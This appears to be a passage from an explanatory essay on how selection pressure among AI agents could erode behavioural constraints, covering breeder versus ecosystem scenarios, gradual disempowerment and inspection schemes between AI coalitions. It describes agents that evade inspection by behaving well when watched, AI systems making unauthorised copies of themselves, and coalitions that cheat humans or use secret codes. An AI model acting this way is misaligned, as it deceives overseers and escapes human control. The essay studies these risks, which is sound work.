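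Testing can also miss rare failures, because it reveals only how a system behaves in the cases tried. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that this will become a serious problem as AI systems grow more complex. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in a million decisions. A test of 100,000 decisions has only about a 10% chance of revealing this, yet a coalition that makes a million decisions a day would break the rule about once a day.

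Inspection can favour agents that evade it. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning by Müller and colleagues that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape control. Suppose 1,000 agents break a rule, and inspectors catch and delete 990 of them. The other 10 escape because they behave well when watched. If the owners make new agents by copying the survivors, every rule-breaker in the next generation will also behave well when watched.

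### Whether people remain in charge of the selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI development is more like domestication than natural selection in the wild. They agreed with him that AIs reproducing and competing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responded similarly to a 2026 paper by Müller and colleagues. That paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which AIs to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry classes AI developers' current selection methods as breeder scenarios because humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that ecosystem scenarios are further away than the paper suggests.

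Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Since nobody knows how soon that might happen, they call for regulation now.

Whether human control would protect constraints depends on what people select for. If customers prefer assistants that never refuse a request, developers will remove the tendency to refuse. Selection can also produce the measured result in an unwanted way. In another essay from 2007, on group selection, Yudkowsky described an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly bred from groups of flour beetles with few adults. The beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae rather than having fewer offspring.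 A company that selected teams of agents for few recorded complaints might similarly end up with teams that were good at preventing customers from complaining.

Still, breeders can choose to keep a constraint even when it loses money, which would not happen under selection without human control. The dispute therefore matters for how long people will have that choice. To monitor this, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the system around a model as well as the model's abilities. Regulators would use measurable thresholds to decide when a deployment could evolve enough to justify controls on copying, inheritance or selection. For example, a customer-service system that rewrites its own instructions every night and keeps the versions that sell most might need such controls even if the underlying model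 had passed every safety test.

### Constraints that protect humans

Competition between groups favors treating outsiders well when they can repay it or retaliate. Humans can do both today, since AI companies need customers, workers and legal permission. Hendrycks argues that AIs far more capable than humans would gain little by cooperating with humans, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. All-AI groups would also outcompete mixed groups unless the humans contributed something. He therefore expects selection between groups to make AIs kind to one another and hostile to humans.

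The human evidence points more towards indifference to outsiders than towards hostility, unless the outsiders have something worth taking. But humans own land, power stations and computers that AI coalitions might want.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI deliberately turning against them. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work, spending and political support. As AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less power to correct them.

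To competing groups of agents, humans would change from useful partners into outsiders who cannot repay good treatment. Suppose honest dealing with humans slows a coalition's growth by 1% but increases its trade with them by 10%. If humans account for 20% of its trade, honesty increases its total trade by 2%, which more than offsets the slower growth if growth rises in proportion to trade. If their share falls to 5%, honesty adds only 0.5%, and the coalition would grow faster by cheating them. Competition could therefore begin to select against the constraint even if the agents' values had not changed.

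### What agreements between coalitions could change

Some constraints benefit every coalition if all coalitions keep them. A coalition that refuses to develop a deadly virus also makes its rivals safer, so it gains no advantage over them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary gene that saves its whole species from extinction. Because carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, the gene does not become more common. Competition will not spread such a constraint, but coalitions that understand the danger could agree to keep it.

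Any agreement would need inspection, and Shulman suggests how superorganisms might carry it out. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. The inspectors would search for violations, and any of them could alert the rest of the world to one. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it difficult to use secret codes. Regularly resetting them to a saved state would keep them from passing military secrets to their own side.

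An agreement could work without perfect inspection. If breaking the constraint makes a coalition grow 1% faster, and inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it in each generation, a penalty of more than 10% of the coalition's size would be enough to deter it. The other coalitions would need the strength and the will to impose that penalty. Inspection would also have to keep up with agents' ability to hide violations.

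Carlsmith distinguishes between competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race, and competition in which one side prefers the result. In the first case, all sides have a reason to agree, and he hopes that better technology will make agreements easier. In the second, a coalition that values growth for its own sake has no reason to accept limits on growth. Others would have to prevent such a coalition from arising or becoming powerful.

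Carlsmith and Shulman see a serious danger in that much control. Shulman notes that an army of inspectors with identical values could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but could equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state. Carlsmith also warns of stagnation and incompetence, but still thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition. Hanson would probably object even to well-run controls, because he wants AI cultures to be free to change about as much as human cultures would have.

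Constraints would be easiest to protect early. In the 1% handicap example, the constrained coalition is still 82% of its rival's size after 20 generations and can bargain almost as an equal. After 500 generations it is less than 1% as large, and the rival has little to gain from an agreement. Shulman recommended choosing and testing the first emulations carefully for benevolent values, so that any later agreement would be between coalitions that already had them.
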